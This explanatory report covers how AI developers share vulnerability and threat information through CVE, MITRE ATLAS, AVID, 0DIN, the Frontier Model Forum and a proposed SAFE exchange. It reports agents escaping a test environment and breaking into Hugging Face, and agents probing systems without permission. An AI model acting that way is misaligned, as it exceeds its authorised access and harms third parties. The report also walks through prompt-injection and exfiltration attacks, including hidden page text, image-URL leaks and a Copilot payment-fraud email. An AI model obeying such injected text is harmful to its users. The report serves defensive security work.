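# Sharing threat intelligence and vulnerability data between developers of different kinds of AI models

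## Vulnerabilities, threats and kinds of AI model

Developers of AI models learn about attacks on one another's models from public catalogues, programmes that take reports from outside researchers, and private exchanges, much as software firms do. Each piece of information comes from an attack on one model, and the developer who reads it usually has a different one. Whether it applies to the second model depends on the kind of information and on how the two models differ.

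In a hypothetical case, a developer is building a model that accepts images and text and answers questions about scanned invoices. She reads a report of an attack on another company's text-only chatbot. The attacker had hidden instructions in a web page as white text on a white background. When a user asked the chatbot to summarise the page, it followed those instructions and wrote earlier parts of the conversation into the address of an image. When the chat window fetched the image, it sent that text to the attacker's server. The report gives the chatbot's version, the wording of the hidden instructions, the server's address, the version of the open-source library that displays the chatbot's answers, and the changes the company made afterwards, and the developer has to decide whether any of this is relevant to her model.

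### The basic terms

A weakness is a general kind of flaw, while a vulnerability is a specific flaw that an attacker can exploit in a particular system. The chatbot combined two weaknesses. Language models do not reliably distinguish their user's instructions from text they are merely reading, and some display software fetches images from any address that appears in a model's output. The vulnerabilities are the specific instances of these weaknesses in that version of the chatbot. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, uses "flaw" more broadly, for any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a safety or security policy, with or without an attacker.

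A threat is somebody with the means and the wish to exploit a vulnerability. Threat intelligence is analysed information about who these people are, what they want, and which methods and infrastructure they use. A technique is a general method of attack. The technique in the case is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The attack artifact is the specific thing that carries out the technique, which here is the page with its exact wording.

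The server's address is an indicator, an observable sign of an attack or attacker. In ordinary security, indicators are mostly file hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents) and network addresses. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in datasets and altered training scripts. Its examples so far are conventional indicators, namely hashes of malicious model files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and a network address associated with those files.

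Papers define "incident" differently. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, follows a cybersecurity definition that includes events that only potentially endanger a system. Longpre and colleagues use the word only for real events that have already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. Under this narrower definition, the chatbot's leak was an incident, but the event would have been a near miss if the chat window had blocked the request for the image.

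### How conventional software security shares flaws

The established routine for handling the bug in the display library starts with an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which dates from 1999. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, often the product's supplier, assign an identifier to each flaw and publish a record of it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require the record to name at least one affected product, state the type or cause of the flaw and link to a public reference. The record should also list the versions that contain a fix, though a flaw should get its identifier whether or not a fix exists.

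Much of the rulebook covers how to count vulnerabilities. Flaws that a supplier can fix independently of one another get separate identifiers. Products that are vulnerable because they contain the same faulty code share one identifier, but products with similar flaws in their own code should each get a separate one. This makes the identifier useful across companies, because everyone who ships the same faulty library looks up the same entry.

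The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a companion to CVE that lists kinds of flaw, and a CVE record should use it to classify the vulnerability's cause. CWE entries cite real vulnerabilities as observed examples. According to Cisco, newer examples from AI products are listed under SQL injection (input that a database ends up running as a command), path traversal and code injection, all much older than chatbots. CWE also has an entry for prompt injection. To find this weakness, CWE (2024) recommends testing with known attacks and advises testers to "adjust the attacks to be more specific to the model or system".

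The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that this score is not a measure of risk. Version 4.0 has four groups of metrics: Base, Threat, Environmental and Supplemental. Base metrics describe the flaw, and suppliers and researchers can fill them in. Rapid7 (2023) explains that only the organisation using the product can supply the Threat and Environmental values, because they depend on its situation. The CVE Program (2026) recorded in its notes of a July forum that the identifier does not settle what to fix first either.

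The supplier then patches the flaw by correcting the code and releasing a new version, which users install. The developer in the example can easily act on this half of the report. She checks the list of components in her product and upgrades the library if the product includes an affected version and uses the faulty function. It makes no difference that her model reads images and the other one does not.

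### Where learned behaviour breaks the routine

The routine assumes that other people can reproduce the fault, that somebody can list the affected versions, and that a fix exists. In training, the chatbot acquired a tendency to follow instructions written in white text on a white page, and all three assumptions are doubtful for this behaviour.

Attacks are hard to reproduce because most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same page may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Attackers also have many variants to choose from. Bieringer and colleagues note that attacks of this sort work through data and can arise query by query, and that researchers have found dozens and sometimes hundreds of methods for computing a harmful change to an input. Outsiders often cannot rerun the attack because the model and its data are trade secrets. Bieringer and colleagues therefore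 propose documenting the mechanism and demonstrating it on a second, public model. In their example, a string makes a language model repeat sensitive training data, and other companies could then check their own models for the same fault. The proposal is sensible, but it fails if the reporter has misidentified the mechanism, and they concede that finding it may be "hard to impossible".

Even identifying the system that has a flaw can be hard. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, Anthropic's model family, which has several versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location. Most of the reporting systems the researchers surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the other details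 to free text.

A list of affected versions works only if affected systems can be separated from unaffected ones. For learned behaviour, that may not be possible. Bieringer and colleagues hold that the known weaknesses of AI are generally independent of the model, so an attack by altered input may affect anything that takes input. The CVE rule about shared code does not help much either. If a jailbreak (an input that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse) works on two models that two companies trained separately, the finding would get two identifiers, if it got any, because the models share no faulty code. Many models also run only on their developers' servers, and OpenAI, for one, will generally not reserve an identifier for a flaw there.

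Whether the behaviour is a security problem also depends on where the model is used. Bieringer and colleagues observe that a vision system that an attacker can trick into confusing red with green endangers people when used in a self-driving car, but only mixes up apples when used at a supermarket checkout.

A flaw in a model can also be harder to fix than one in a software library, where a programmer can point to the faulty line. The model's flaw may come from polluted data, from weights that the developer took over from somebody else, or from code that affected training, and it may be impossible to prove which. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) notes that analysts have to examine behaviour and data as well as code. More training can make a model obey hidden text less often but can't guarantee that it never will, and a filter in front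 of the model stops only some wordings. Under the CVE rules, the ability to get past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. On a plain reading, this keeps most new wordings that get past a safety filter off the CVE list. They have no agreed severity score either, though Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a class of problem which nobody will ever fully solve needs one all the more.

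People in the field draw opposite conclusions from these difficulties. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for keeping the CVE system as it is and leaving models out of it. It says an identifier should help users find and fix a specific flaw, which a statement that all models are open to a family of attacks does not do. NVIDIA compares the model to a database under SQL injection, where the fault lies with the application that passed on a dangerous query. It allows one possible exception, a model whose training data somebody deliberately poisoned, because others can track the resulting weight file. Bieringer and colleagues argue instead that existing reporting practice is "doomed to fail" for AI security, and that new reports should record which of the known weaknesses attackers actually exploit.

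NVIDIA makes AI models and software itself, and its comparison is not quite fair. An application can pass text to a database in a form that the database will never execute, but language models offer no separation as firm as that. Still, people in the CVE Program partly agree with NVIDIA. The program's rules forbid refusing an identifier merely because the technology is AI, but its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record its AI working group as saying that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, treats it as an open question whether AI vulnerabilities are a separate category. Even without an answer, the developer with the invoices can expect to find the library in the CVE list, but not the chatbot's obedience.

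### How models differ

AI models can differ in at least six ways. Modality is the kind of data a model takes in and puts out, such as text, images or sound. It determines what an attacker can alter, which for the invoice model includes pixels as well as words. Architecture is the design of the network. Most language models are transformers, while many image classifiers are convolutional networks, an older design. Two models of the same modality can have different architectures. Size usually means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

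A model's lineage is the data it learned from and, often, the base model it was built on. A base model is a pretrained model that developers train further to make other models. Bieringer and colleagues mention medical applications that developers built on Llama, a family of language models with openly available weights. Such a product has a new name and purpose, but it may have kept flaws from the original weights.

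Access refers to whether outsiders can download a model's weights or only send it queries. Krawczyk and colleagues describe the usual categories of attack: white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model; black-box attacks, in which the attacker observes only inputs and outputs; and grey-box attacks, which exploit similarities between models. Access also matters to defenders, because a company can change a hosted model for all its users at once but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

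Lastly, the models differ in how they are used. A chatbot answers its user, whereas an agent also acts, for instance by sending email or running code. The same hidden instruction may lead a chatbot to give a bad summary and an agent to pay a fake invoice.

Models can differ on one of these dimensions and be similar on another. A company's small and large models, for example, are often close in lineage, sharing an architecture and much of their training data. If a record gives only a product name, readers have to work out the model's size and lineage themselves.

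### The stages of development

How a developer can use a report depends on her model's stage of development. During data collection, she gathers the text and images the model will learn from. Data poisoning happens at this stage, when an attacker plants training data that gives the model a flaw of his choosing. Pretraining, the long first training run on that data, produces the base model. In further training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and she can include examples of known attacks. In evaluation, she tests the model, including with attacks. After release, the model is exposed to users and real attackers, and the developer can use monitoring, filters and software patches.

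A warning about a poisoned dataset is easy to act on before pretraining but may require a new training run afterwards. Krawczyk and colleagues describe a taxonomy by Pispa and colleagues that sorts AI vulnerabilities by the phase in which they arise: malicious libraries in development, poisoned datasets in training, and adversarial inputs in deployment. Flaws tend to show up later than they are introduced. For example, a poisoned document enters during training, but the flaw it causes may stay hidden until somebody uses the right trigger on the released model.

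### Five kinds of shared information

The report on the chatbot mixes five kinds of information, and each needs something different to stay valid for another model.

- Flaws in shared components, such as the bug in the display library, hold for any product that contains the component in an affected version and uses the faulty part.
- Attack techniques, the kind of entry that the catalogue MITRE ATLAS collects, hold where the other system offers the same opening; for prompt injection that means outside material, which on an invoice may be printed in the picture.
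- Attack artifacts, such as the exact wording on the web page, hold only if the other model reacts to that particular input as the first one did, and a developer has to try them to find out.
- Intelligence about attackers, such as the server's address, depends less on the model than on whether the same people are still active, still use the same infrastructure and have a reason to attack the new target.
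- Countermeasures hold if the flaw has the same cause in the other system, if the defence fits into that system, and if attackers have not yet learned to get around it.

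## Public catalogues of attacks and vulnerabilities

No public catalogue covers all five kinds of information. MITRE ATLAS describes methods of attack, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects reports of failures in AI products, and the AI Incident Database collects events that caused harm. Mozilla's 0DIN programme publishes jailbreaks and similar findings from outside researchers, while OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, lists general risks. The developer of the invoice model can find something relevant in each, but rarely enough to tell whether an attack works on her own model.

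### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS comes from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, it began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the methods attackers use against ordinary computer networks. MITRE (2023) says ATLAS contains both real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its flaws.

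The catalogue has four parts. Tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and techniques are the methods for achieving them. Mitigations are general defences, and case studies describe particular attacks. The July 2026 version lists 16 tactics, of which 14 have a counterpart in ATT&CK (MITRE, 2026). The other two are AI Model Access, which ranges from sending queries to a model to knowing its internals, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a stand-in for the target model.

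Counts of the other parts vary from page to page. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique), 26 mitigations and 33 case studies for September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 techniques and 42 case studies. CyberDefenders lists 57 case studies and about 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques, for May 2026. Most of the differences probably come from which release a page describes and whether its count includes sub-techniques. Technique numbers in the July data run up to 115 with gaps, so the highest number is not the number of techniques.

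The catalogue is also growing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes a new version every month. It also reports that a project with 16 companies, most of them banks or security firms, contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

The closest thing ATLAS has to a model type is a platform label, which MITRE uses to mark techniques as applying to predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "enterprise", meaning the surrounding organisation. The labels do not distinguish text from images, one architecture from another, or hosted models from downloadable ones. The invoice model is generative, but because it reads pictures, its developer should also look through the predictive AI techniques, which include attacks on image classifiers.

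### A case study, field by field

One ATLAS case study concerns a commercial product that blocks websites that imitate real companies to steal passwords. It combines several image classifiers, which detect different signs of fraud, such as similarity to a known brand or the presence of a form. The table covers the fields of MITRE's record.

| Field | Content | Use to the developer of another model |
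|---|---|---|
| Type | Incident (the alternative is "exercise") | Real attackers found the method worth trying |
| Actor | Unknown | No help in judging whether the same people would attack her |
| Target | Commercial phishing-page detector | Shows the task, but no version or architecture |
| Reporter | Norton Research Group | Somebody to ask for details |
| Date | December 2022, added to ATLAS in September 2025 | The classifiers are probably older than the ones she uses |
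| Description | Attackers altered brand logos by hand; the brand classifier missed the fakes, but other classifiers caught them | A method to test, and a defence to consider |
| References | A research paper and its supplementary material | A place to look for examples |

The developer of another image classifier can learn the most from this. She should try simple alterations by hand before the elaborate computed ones in the research literature, because the attackers used the simple ones. If the invoice model identifies suppliers by their logos, attackers could exploit it in a similar way, and it may lack the separate classifiers that protected the phishing detector. The developer of a text-only chatbot, which has no logos to alter, can still adopt the idea of several independent checks, but the case is no evidence that they would work on text.

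Case studies also break an attack into steps and match each to a technique. Prompt Risk DB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a copy of one such record, includes the later steps of a red-team exercise. The team used the target model and its data to compute altered inputs offline, accessed the running model through an exposed API, tested the inputs, and replayed them to carry out the attack. Developers can check whether any step would fail on their own system. If outsiders cannot obtain the model's weights, they cannot repeat this attack in the same form, though they might prepare the inputs on a substitute model.

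Some records include the attack artifact. In one exercise, the security firm Zenity sent an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give a user the attackers' bank details for a wire transfer. MITRE publishes the full text of the email. It is clearly relevant to the invoice developer, but she would have to rewrite it before using it because it names Copilot's search function and message format.

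MITRE describes countermeasures in less detail than attacks. In another case study, which closely resembles the attack on the hypothetical chatbot, instructions in a shared document made Google's Bard put a user's conversation into the address of an image. MITRE notes that Google has fixed the flaw, but can only guess that Google now filters the data in such addresses.

### Feasible, demonstrated and realized

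Since September 2025, MITRE has also given techniques a maturity level based on the evidence that they work. A technique is feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting, demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system, and realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter describe filtering the website by these levels as a way to prioritize between emerging and mature threats.

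That is a reasonable use, but the levels don't measure risk. Risk depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, and maturity bears only on likelihood. A feasible technique may need conditions that few attackers have, such as full access to the weights. A demonstrated technique has worked under more realistic conditions, but only for people whose job was to show that it could. At least one attacker has found a realized technique worth using, though the attack may have failed. In the phishing case, attackers used altered images on fake websites, but the product blocked the sites.

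The levels are even less informative about a particular model type. The technique "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" applies to predictive, generative and agentic AI, but MITRE gives it a single level, realized, so a reader cannot tell which of the three types has been attacked this way. A sub-technique can also have a lower level than its parent. The sub-technique for acquiring datasets is only demonstrated, and "Search Open Technical Databases" is demonstrated while its sub-technique for journals and conference papers is only feasible. A developer therefore has to check the sub-technique and then the case studies to see what kind of system the evidence comes from. A low level may also just mean that victims have not reported attacks.

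### AVID after its rebuild

AVID belongs to a US nonprofit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. It used to cover all kinds of machine learning. According to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*, since its 2026 rebuild it covers general-purpose AI: generative models with open weights, closed models behind a programming interface, developer tools, and applications and agents. Older records remain as legacy entries. A specialised image classifier like the one in the phishing case would now be out of scope, so developers of such models will find less new material there.

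The rebuild added 277 reports to AVID. Some are CVE records for software in the AI supply chain and for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Others are findings from firms such as Wiz and Mindgard, or results from automated tests of language models with tools such as garak. AVID can therefore list both a flaw in a web server and a bad answer from a language model.

AVID-2026-R0018, one of the new entries, describes a vulnerability in GPT Academic, an application built on language models. Developers who do not run GPT Academic do not have this vulnerability, whichever model they use. The R in the identifier stands for "report". AVID used to have a second class of entry for vulnerabilities, but Majumdar writes that it will add no new ones for now because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

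The description is more widely useful. According to it, prompt injection can lead to remote code execution, meaning an attacker's text ends up running as a program on somebody's machine. This can happen wherever software runs code that a model writes. If the invoice model writes small scripts to add up figures, its developer should check how her product runs them. The developer of an image classifier that only outputs a label has nothing comparable to check.

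AVID's own scheme classifies failures as security, ethics or performance problems, and also by stage of development. Since the rebuild, users can apply ATLAS techniques, CVSS scores or a scheme of their own to the same records. This is convenient for a company that already has its own scheme, but a new label adds no evidence about other models. Two more entries that Majumdar mentions, a path traversal flaw in DB-GPT and an authorisation bypass in Lunary, are ordinary software flaws and matter only to people who use those programs.

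### The AI Incident Database and OWASP's lists

The AI Incident Database is organised around harms. Bieringer and colleagues counted more than 1,000 entries in June 2025, drawn from news media and research papers and mostly unrelated to security. The database can show a developer what happens when a certain use of AI goes wrong and who is affected, but it usually doesn't include the input that caused the failure. It overlaps with ATLAS in a few places. For example, an ATLAS case study on "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen passwords to run hosted language models at the owner's expense, links to incident 898 in the database.

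OWASP is best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, and it has a similar Top 10 for language model applications. Both lists consist of categories, like CWE's kinds of flaw. CyberDefenders recommend ATLAS for techniques and real cases, and OWASP for vocabulary and for framing risks. The invoice developer can use an OWASP category as a reminder to test for prompt injection, but she will not find the wording of an attack that worked on a product like hers. However, the categories go out of date more slowly than individual attacks do, and they depend less on who happened to report what.

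### 0DIN's two tiers

Mozilla's 0DIN comes closest to supplying ready-made tests. *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026) describes a weekly export with two tiers. Most records contain only the type of vulnerability, the affected model, the finder's name and a summary of the risk. A small, vetted set also includes the prompts that triggered the behaviour, variants of those prompts for industries such as medicine and finance, the model's responses, and signatures for detecting the attack in live traffic.

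The open metadata shows a developer that somebody got past a given model's safeguards in a given way, but it doesn't include enough for her to try the attack. A record from the vetted tier lets her run the prompt on her own model the same day. If her model reads images, she can also test the prompt printed on an invoice, and the financial variants may suit her particularly well. Attackers can read the same prompts, which is presumably why 0DIN reviews records before releasing them in full. Thal expects the vetted tier to grow as more records pass review.

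Each export is versioned and timestamped, so a developer who records which week's export she used can later repeat exactly the same test. The other catalogues mostly leave it to their users to make tests repeatable.

### A jailbreak that works three times in ten

If a researcher finds a jailbreak that works in three out of ten attempts on one version of one hosted chatbot, should a catalogue list it as a vulnerability?

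An attack that works only some of the time can still belong in a catalogue. Some conventional software bugs appear only when two operations overlap in a certain order, and they still get CVE identifiers. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. This is 83% for five attempts and 97% for ten, provided that the company does not block the account first.

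However, a success rate based on ten attempts is imprecise. With three successes, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 11% to about 60%. Ten failures after an update also don't prove that the company has fixed the problem. If the update only reduced the rate from 30% to 10%, ten failures in a row would still happen about 35% of the time. For the same reason, a developer of another model who sees the prompt fail ten times can't conclude that her model is immune.

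Defining the flaw is harder. If a slightly different wording of the prompt works four times in ten, it may exploit the same vulnerability or a second one, and there is no faulty line of code to settle which. In the next version of the chatbot, the first wording may fail and the second may work. In ATLAS, the finding would be an instance of an existing technique and might at most become a case study. It would not belong in the AI Incident Database until it caused harm. It fits in 0DIN, which records the affected model and the type of vulnerability, and in AVID as a report.

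AVID therefore seems right, in this case, to collect reports before defining "vulnerability". Other developers need an accurate record of the prompt, the model and its version, the date, the number of attempts and successes, and how the researcher decided what counted as a success. They can use that record in much the same way whether or not they call the result a vulnerability.

### The case against existing disclosure

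In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer and colleagues go further and argue that no adaptation of existing reporting will do for AI security. Three of their premises are familiar from the comparison with ordinary software: the general weaknesses of AI are already public, trade secrets keep outsiders from checking an incident, and the severity of a flaw depends on the application. They add four about the work of reporting:

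1. Each harmful input can be an incident of its own, so there may be far too many for a process in which engineers, lawyers and press officers work on every case.
2. Companies keep a report secret for an agreed time so that the supplier can repair the flaw, and for many attacks on large models there is no reliable repair.
3. Somebody has to take responsibility for a flaw, but when its origin is unclear, teams tend to assume that it is another team's job.
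4. A report has to describe the application and also leave it aside to show whether the flaw is more general.

They also reject the alternative of reporting attacks in the same way as other AI failures. The draft standards for such reports build on an OECD format with 29 fields, which cover matters such as who was harmed and how, but none covers attackers or the weaknesses they exploit.

Existing systems for cataloguing attacks and vulnerabilities can be extended to AI, and to some extent they already have been. ATLAS extends ATT&CK with two new tactics and many new techniques. AVID takes in CVE records and lets users apply CVSS scores. Many of the remedies in *Mind the Gap* also build on current practice. Bieringer and colleagues want reports to give exact version numbers and to draw on model cards (the short descriptions that developers publish with their models) and lists of a system's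 AI components. To cope with volume, they suggest "disclosure datasets", in which organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, similar to 0DIN's weekly export. They also want an independent third party to oversee reporting, which would be a new institution, as the CVE Program once was.

The premise that everybody knows the general weaknesses of AI is weaker than it looks, because people may still not know which wording works on which model, and a catalogue can record that. The premise about trade secrets is only partly convincing, because closed commercial software gets CVE identifiers too. However, researchers usually have a copy of that software to experiment on, while a hosted model stays on its developer's servers.

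The premise about repairs is much harder to answer. Adding fields to a form will not produce a patch, and without a patch it is unclear how long a report should stay secret or when anyone can close it. This is a good reason not to copy the timetable of software disclosure, but it does not show that every adaptation must fail. The success of ATLAS, which the paper cites as an overview of known weaknesses, is evidence against that claim.

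### Gaps and duplicates in the data

Bieringer and colleagues also compared nine databases as of June 2025. The largest, the OECD's AI incident monitor, had more than 4,500 entries, while AVID had 53 and ATLAS 31 case studies. Only the three databases that took direct submissions contained incidents that others could reproduce. The other six included ATLAS, AVID and the AI Incident Database, which relied on research papers and the media. People who report their own findings can presumably supply details that a journalist leaves out. The comparison covers the databases' size and scope, but not how many events they have in common or whether they would classify the same event alike.

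The catalogues partly overlap. The ATLAS case study on ProKYC, a tool that makes fake identity documents and videos, links to incident 819 in the AI Incident Database. AVID's software can import ATLAS case studies and CVE records, so one event may have entries in three catalogues. Anyone who adds up the catalogues' totals, or treats agreement between them as independent confirmation, will overestimate the evidence.

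Reporting is also uneven. In one ATLAS case study, researchers at the firm Lumia took login tokens from the memory of desktop applications for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, which let them impersonate the user. MITRE records the companies' responses. Anthropic closed the report as informational because the attacker must already have access to the machine. OpenAI also closed it and said that a patch was up to Microsoft. Microsoft said the attack did not cross the kind of security boundary that merits a CVE. A developer who searched only the CVE list would probably miss this attack. ATLAS is also patchy in other cases. Among its case studies numbered 26 to 36, seven are exercises and four are incidents, although CyberDefenders call the collection "real attacks on real systems".

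Catalogue entries often omit model versions and success rates. The target field in an ATLAS case study may contain only a product name, such as "Slack AI" or "Google Bard", even though the underlying model can change while the name stays the same. There is no separate field for the number of attempts or successes. Dates can also be less precise than they appear. The record on malicious models at Hugging Face gives 25 February 2025, but a second field marks the date as accurate only to the year.

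Automation may fill some of these gaps and create others. AVID now has a tool that drafts a report ready for submission from a single web address. Majumdar introduced it because earlier contributors disliked the long form. The tool should bring in more reports, but it cannot supply a success rate that is missing from the page, and it may copy the page's mistakes into the catalogue.

As CVE submissions grew in 2026, NIST narrowed the range of records that it enriches in its National Vulnerability Database. Enrichment means adding a severity score, a type of weakness and a list of affected products in a form that software can search. Bieringer and colleagues had earlier reported that the database contained CVSS scores for all published CVE records, but developers can no longer rely on this for new ones. If NIST does not enrich the record for an AI library, an automatic search by product may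 fail to find it, and users may mistake a missing score for a low one. The invoice developer should therefore also read the security notices from the suppliers of the libraries in her product.

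## Private exchanges and coordinated disclosure

Developers also share information privately, and outside researchers often report a flaw to the company concerned before they tell anyone else. These private channels can carry details that public catalogues tend to leave out, such as the full text of a jailbreak or the accounts an attacker used. However, only members receive this information, and the developer of the invoice model does not belong to most of these channels.

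### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for the largest AI developers. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response is the work of containing and recovering from an incident, done mostly by the affected company's staff.

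Suppose hidden text on an invoice makes the invoice model send one customer's records to another. The developer responds by switching off the feature that sends messages and finding out who received the records. Notifying a regulator, if a law requires it, is reporting, and telling other developers how the text got past her filter is sharing. Her own staff need the logs within minutes, the regulator needs to know who was harmed, and other developers need the invoice image but not the customers' names.

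The Forum keeps the activities apart mainly because it expects companies to say less in an exchange if what they say can trigger a duty to report. It also warns that very broad definitions of an incident make serious events hard to find among trivial ones, and that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause already. It would leave near misses mostly to voluntary sharing. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions. Still, if developers had to notify a regulator every time a filter blocked an attack, the notices would soon go unread.

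In the United States, it is unclear which incidents the law already covers. LawAI analysed an AI security incident with limited financial harm and no injuries, and could not say with confidence that existing state laws required anybody to report it. On 12 November 2026, members of President Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA. Singapore's prime minister has suggested that interested countries first agree on common incident categories and then work out how to exchange the information securely, The Straits Times reports in *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. He wants to include near misses that current rules do not cover.

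### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories that the agreement covers:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws**, such as jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model go wrong), data poisoning and other ways around a model's safeguards.
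- **Threats**, meaning attempts to get unauthorised access to advanced models or to manipulate them, with information about the attackers, their routes of attack and indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

The vulnerabilities category covers techniques and attack artifacts, and the threats category covers intelligence about attackers. Capabilities of concern, by contrast, do not describe an attack. If one company finds that its model can help design a pathogen, another company training a model of similar size and lineage learns what to test for, but the finding is of no use to the developer of an image classifier. The Forum's examples do not include bugs in shared software, for which the CVE list already exists.

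The agreement also limits how members may use the information, and the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses. While building a model, a member may use the information for safety-specific training (including generating synthetic examples to close known gaps), evaluations and safety research. Once a model is running, the member may use the information to detect threats, monitor for misuse or unusual behaviour, improve safeguards and repair vulnerabilities in its own systems. Members may also use it to prepare for incidents and write internal safety policies.

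A member that receives a collection of jailbreaks may therefore train its model to refuse them. On a plain reading, it is not allowed to use them to make the model more capable in general or to study a competitor's product. The restriction matters because a jailbreak that includes the model's response is also a sample of a competitor's output, and a report on a dangerous capability reveals the competitor's progress. The line will not always be clear, since a model that gets better at recognising malicious code has probably also got better at understanding code. The Forum's brief does not explain who checks that members keep to the limits.

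The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that in the first year members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reports that the Forum used the agreement to write guidance and build evaluation datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or cybersecurity that may have a harmless or harmful purpose. The May 2026 brief adds that the shared information led to concrete improvements at member firms.

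All of this is the Forum's own account. Neither document says how many items members exchanged, names a flaw that one company fixed because of another's warning, or includes any before-and-after measurements. The Forum could publish some figures without helping attackers, such as how many of the shared jailbreaks worked on the recipients' models and how many still worked a month later. There is good reason to believe that the exchange takes place, but little evidence so far about how useful it is.

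The Forum plans to try the arrangement with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of frontier models. That order makes sense if the aim is to connect companies with similar models. It also means the invoice developer will probably wait a long time for an invitation, even though her model may be vulnerable to some of the same jailbreaks.

### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

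A second group of companies, the Open Secure AI Alliance, wants to collect a different kind of information. Nvidia announced this coalition for developing and sharing security tools days after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented the alliance's draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, on 4 August. SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which people in aviation can confidentially report what went wrong.

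Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report, including cases where an AI system enters a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would have to report these events regardless of intent, though a company could explain that its agent had mistaken a real network for a simulation.

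Unlike the Forum's first category, which covers flaws in a model, these definitions are based on what an agent does. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot print forbidden text belongs in the Forum's exchange but matches none of the events Axios lists. Prompt injection that makes an agent leak a customer's files would fit both. SAFE would therefore be most useful to agent developers and of little use to the developer of an image classifier, which only outputs a label.

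The draft has a deadline for each stage:

1. Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible. For customers, Cybersecurity Dive gives a limit of 72 hours after a credible exposure of data.
2. They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it.
4. They provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

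Because the early reports need only contain facts, this timetable partly addresses the Forum's worry about premature analysis. Members would also have to preserve the prompts, the log of the agent's steps, its calls to other software, and its permissions and credentials. An executive at Nvidia compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder. They can be useful even to developers whose agents use quite different models. If the records show that the agent found a password with far too many privileges, the remedy is to restrict those privileges, and the model's architecture hardly matters.

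SAFE would require members to report certain near misses, while the Forum would leave sharing them voluntary. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects these to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes anything about an agent that probes a boundary and fails. That is a good point, but near misses will be difficult to define. If an agent makes 10,000 calls to other software in a day and one in a thousand is refused for lack of permission, its operator has ten possible near misses, most of them ordinary mistakes. A workable rule might count only attempts that would have caused a reportable incident if a separate control had not stopped them.

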